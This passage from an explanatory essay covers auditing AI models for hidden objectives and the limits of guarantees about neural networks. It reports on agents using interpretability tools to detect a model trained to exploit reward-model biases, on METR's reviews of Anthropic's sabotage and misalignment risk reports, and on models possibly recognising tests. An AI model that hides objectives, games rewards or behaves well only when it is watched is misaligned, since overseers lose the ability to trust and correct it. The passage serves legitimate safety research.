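Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave NLAs to AI agents and asked them to audit the model with the 47 trained biases. An agent succeeded if it established that the model had an internal representation that it was exploiting reward-model biases. Finding only a biased behavior, such as adding chocolate to recipes, did not count as success.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Both the SAEs and the NLAs were trained on generic text that didn't include the invented documents.

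NLAs did not help in every version. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, they often found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and an NLA gave them no advantage. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases that agents found. An NLA's output also depended on the layer it was trained on. Output from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases, while output from two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the concept behind them.

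The successful NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the invented documents. If its descriptions mention the Oxford study, that is good evidence that the audited model learned about the study. It is weaker evidence that this knowledge was active in a particular vector, and weaker still that it caused a particular answer. To show that the knowledge caused the answer, an auditor would need the kind of intervention that supports the fifth claim.

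### When an audit finds nothing

An auditor can establish a problem from a single case. If they show that the loan network refused an applicant because of their ethnicity, that finding holds even if they can't explain most of the network's other decisions. To show that ethnicity plays no part, they would have to rule out every other way it could affect a decision, including through latents they misread, layers they didn't examine and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

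A failed search is evidence that a model has no problem only to the extent that the search would have found one. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a hidden objective, and an audit detects 15% of them with no false alarms. It identifies 15 models and clears 185, of which 85 have a hidden objective. A cleared model would have a 46% chance of having one, compared with 50% before the audit. Ten independent audits would together detect about 80% of the models with hidden objectives, but audits that use the same tools are likely to miss many of the same models.

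Compute also limits coverage. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each vector it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Developers now use the results of such audits to argue that their models are safe, and outside reviewers assess those arguments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", though some parts needed further analysis.

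Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument about misalignment, the pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. One of the four supporting arguments relies on the company's alignment assessment, but the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, good behaviour in the assessment would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the NLA figures are too rough to show how much weaker.

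In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its account of the evidence but couldn't examine the models. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

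## Does entanglement rule out a guarantee?

METR's reviewers found one company's evidence too weak to rule out misalignment. A much broader claim is that no evidence could guarantee that a network processes its inputs as a person would, because networks entangle their features. Written out, the argument is:

1. To give such a guarantee, someone needs a complete and faithful translation of the network's internal states into human concepts, valid for every input.
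2. Entanglement leaves any such translation incomplete, or leaves several translations that fit equally well.
3. Therefore nobody can give the guarantee.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Proofs that ignore features

In formal verification, a computer program proves that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, has two neurons with values a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and outputs a + b. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

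A simple method tracks the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is too loose because a and b are never positive together. Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives a tighter bound. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 1. If x is negative, then a is 0 and b is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x. This proof works whether a and b each represent one concept, many or none.

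The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, because each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases. Fifty such neurons allow about 10¹⁵ cases. The best verifiers first calculate tighter ranges, then split only where the ranges are still too loose.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 verifiers did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the condition in 1,982 cases and finding an input that broke it in 1,182. Average time limits ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark. The winner's developers had proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks, so its 94% success rate may not carry over to other problems. The runner-up settled 3,108.

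The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the problems for that network let only one pixel vary. Another benchmark had two image-classifying transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. Llama-3.1-8B is roughly 100,000 times larger than either. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its output, and one benchmark includes networks rewritten to be harder to verify while giving exactly the same outputs.

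Some proofs cover every input a network could receive. In one benchmark, networks help keep a controlled system, such as a vehicle, within safe limits, and the condition to be proved must hold in every possible state of the system. These networks have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the competition, the fourth-placed verifier gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

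### What a certified label leaves out

For image classifiers, the usual condition is that the label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to some small amount, called the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved this condition. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks whose training was designed to make such proofs easier:

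| Images | Radius (colour values run from 0 to 255) | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

A wider network for the first task was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%, and the verifier left 14.3% of images undecided. Each proof covers only inputs very close to one test image.

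A proof that the label stays the same does not show how the network arrived at that label. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust at any radius. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them can also be proved robust to small changes, since these leave the grass in place.

Other conditions come closer to specifying the reasons for an output. Several benchmarks require that the output not fall as a particular input rises. For a loan network, the condition might be that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score if everything else stays the same. Proving this would rule out a network in which a higher income lowers the scores of applicants from one district, and the proof wouldn't require finding the network's features for income or district.

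This works because income is a number on the form. Nobody can write a formula for all the images a person would call a cat, or for all the prompts that ask for help with a crime. In the competition's benchmark for text, researchers try to get around this by using a language model to turn a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box that contains these lists and verify that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

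The first premise is therefore false for many useful guarantees. The premise is more plausible for conditions that people can't state in terms of inputs and outputs, such as the one Elhage and colleagues wanted, that features for deception play no part in certain computations. Stating that condition precisely requires finding the features first.

### A guarantee from random tests

Random tests can also support a guarantee without using features, but only a statistical one. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs would pass 3,000 random tests in a row only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So if a model passes all 3,000, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 0.1% of inputs from the same source.

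The bound can be much weaker for some of the inputs from that source. If 2% of loan applicants live in one district, 3,000 tests include about 60 of them, and the bound for that district alone is about 5%.

### Proofs from a partial explanation

Even a partial understanding of a network can make a proof about it much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models had one attention head and no MLP layers, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

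The researchers worked out how the models do this. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and the attention head copies the numbers it attends to. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

One of the proofs relies on attention being a weighted average. If a model is right about certain simpler sequences, it must also be right about the original one. The simpler sequences keep the original's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from it. Checking a few hundred thousand simple cases therefore covers all 16.8 million sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation:

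| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full account of attention and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and gives up less than five percentage points.

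The shorter proofs guarantee less because Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst case for whatever they left unexplained. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, since many of them cancel. Without a proof that they cancel, the bound has to allow for a total of 1.

Something similar happened in the transformers. A single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounted for most of how attention depended on the numbers. Replacing the table of attention scores with this pattern caused little error. But the table is a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

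Interference between features is an error of this kind because it's usually small but can be large in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they're right, entanglement will tend to make proofs about large models either very long or very weak. That is a serious practical obstacle, but an incomplete explanation can still support some guarantee.

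Compact proofs also provide evidence about how a model works. The program that calculates a bound is valid for any weights, but the bound is loose if the explanation doesn't match how the model works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to grade explanations, since more faithful ones lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs. It also cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The 2024 experiments covered only one simple task, so they don't show how well the method works for language models.

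### Estimates in place of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, is also studying methods that don't assume the worst about unexplained errors. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard normal distribution, we can calculate the average output of its ReLU, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, without sampling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. Starting from the inputs, its method calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, correcting for how far the activations depart from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

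Its advantage was greatest for rare events, which random tests are likely to miss. Wu and colleagues hope that training with such estimates could make catastrophic failures much less likely. So far, though, the networks tested have had random rather than trained weights, and their inputs have followed bell curves. The method also estimates an average, so it can't rule out a failure on any particular input.

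### Does entanglement always spoil the translation?

The second premise is too strong as a general claim about entanglement. Peng and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, only one set of directions describes a network's activations concisely, even if there are more features than dimensions. Nobody has shown that a large language model meets those conditions, so the premise may still be true of the models people most want to audit.

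Some information disappears when too many features are active. In the example with French, legal text and verse, a text with all three features had the same activation vector as a text with none. Later layers receive only that vector, so they can't distinguish the two texts either. A faithful translation would include this failure to distinguish them. Entanglement then makes the guarantee false, because the network treats two very different texts as the same, and an auditor might be able to prove that it does.

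Barez and colleagues ask whether researchers should expect a single correct description of a mechanism or accept several. Having several is a problem when they fit the same evidence but disagree about something important, such as whether a loan-approval network refused someone because of their income or their ethnicity. If two descriptions differ only as Celsius differs from Fahrenheit, researchers can use either.

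### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a deliberate change that a person would hardly notice but that changes the network's answer. Such inputs are some of the clearest evidence that networks process images differently from people. Researchers disagree about how much entanglement contributes to this vulnerability.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) offer one explanation, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarises as the view that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but don't survive small changes. In one of the 2019 experiments, the researchers altered images until a network gave them a particular wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network did well on ordinary images, which suggests that the alterations carried real information about the labels.

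The other explanation is interference. An attacker can change the reading of one feature by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it. In the earlier example of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, a feature's squared overlaps with the others total at least 7 on average. With a total of 7, spreading a small change over all the features in the best proportions can move the reading √8 ≈ 2.8 times as far as applying the whole change to the feature itself. If the feature directions were perpendicular, changing the other features would not affect the reading.

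If the first explanation is right, auditors who perfectly separated a network's features would still find some that people don't recognise. If the second is right, the features may be familiar ones that the network detects incorrectly under attack.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the second explanation in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. As features became rarer, superposition increased and the models became easier to attack, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced superposition.

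The researchers couldn't control superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier. But sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately at the same sparsity, which suggests these versions had less superposition. In the last group of layers, strong attacks also activated about 2.8 times as many latents as ordinary images. This evidence is indirect, because an SAE would also have fewer features to rebuild if adversarial training removes fragile patterns, as the 2019 explanation implies.

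Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made more precise predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They calculated the best attack on a small artificial network from the overlaps between the directions for different classes. A standard search found very similar attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

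Their theory also explains why an attack on one model often works on another. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the features in the training data were independent and different models arranged them differently, but 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the models into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image-classifying transformers with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would affect, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but networks can be vulnerable for other reasons.

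Increasing weight decay, an ordinary training choice, can create the same weakness without the narrow layer. When the researchers left the layer out and increased weight decay, the activations varied along fewer directions and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Other results contradict a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of features from how evenly an SAE's latents share the total activation. Four latents with equal shares count as four features, but if one has 97% and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while making networks more robust, when the task was simple and the network had plenty of capacity. With harder tasks or smaller networks, it reduced the number. Since SAEs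 can split one feature into several latents, some of the increase may come from the measure.

Elimadi tried to combine the two explanations in a toy model with 30 strong features, representing robust patterns, and 70 weak ones, representing fragile patterns. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training removed none at two of those levels. However, this result was close to inevitable because the attack could easily overwhelm any weak feature the model kept. The permitted attack was about five times as large as a weak feature at full strength, and the strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones. It is still unknown whether adversarial training does the same to the patterns in real images.

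### Would perfect separation be enough?

Even if an auditor could separate all of a network's features, some might not match any human concept. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarizes the magazine's article, describes a study by Been Kim of Google DeepMind. Chess grandmasters tried to learn concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system, by solving puzzles instead of reading explanations. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas behind the system's moves, but it was hard to tell how much they understood.

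The study suggests that people can learn some of a network's unfamiliar concepts. That helps an auditor who is willing to study them, but a concept that a grandmaster needs special training to learn is not very intuitive. The method also may not work outside chess, since science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand, but hopes that new tools will break them into manageable pieces.

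Auditors would also have to describe the features, which they usually do by looking at examples. A description that correctly predicts a neuron's behaviour on 3,000 random texts has the same statistical guarantee as a model that passes 3,000 tests. It could still be wrong on 0.1% of similar texts, and the guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of text. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token. If the description of each one were wrong 0.1% of the time, about 286 descriptions would be wrong on a typical token.

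The dispute over whether neurons are already clean therefore can't settle the question of guarantees. testingthewaters proposes checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does, especially in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that passed would be useful, but it would have been tested only on the kinds of prompt that somebody had tried. A proof from the weights, like those for the number-reading transformers, also covers inputs that nobody has examined.

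### The claim that survives

The argument does not show that a guarantee is impossible. People can already prove useful properties of small networks with meaningful inputs, such as that a higher income never lowers a score. For a very simple transformer, they can use an explanation of how it works to prove how accurate it is.

A narrower claim has much better support, namely that nobody can currently guarantee a large language model will reach its answer to every possible prompt for reasons people would accept. Entanglement is part of the cause, because it makes features harder to identify and creates errors that are hard to bound in the worst case. But even if each neuron represented only one feature, someone would still have to define acceptable reasons precisely enough to prove something about them, and then find a proof that works for billions of parameters.
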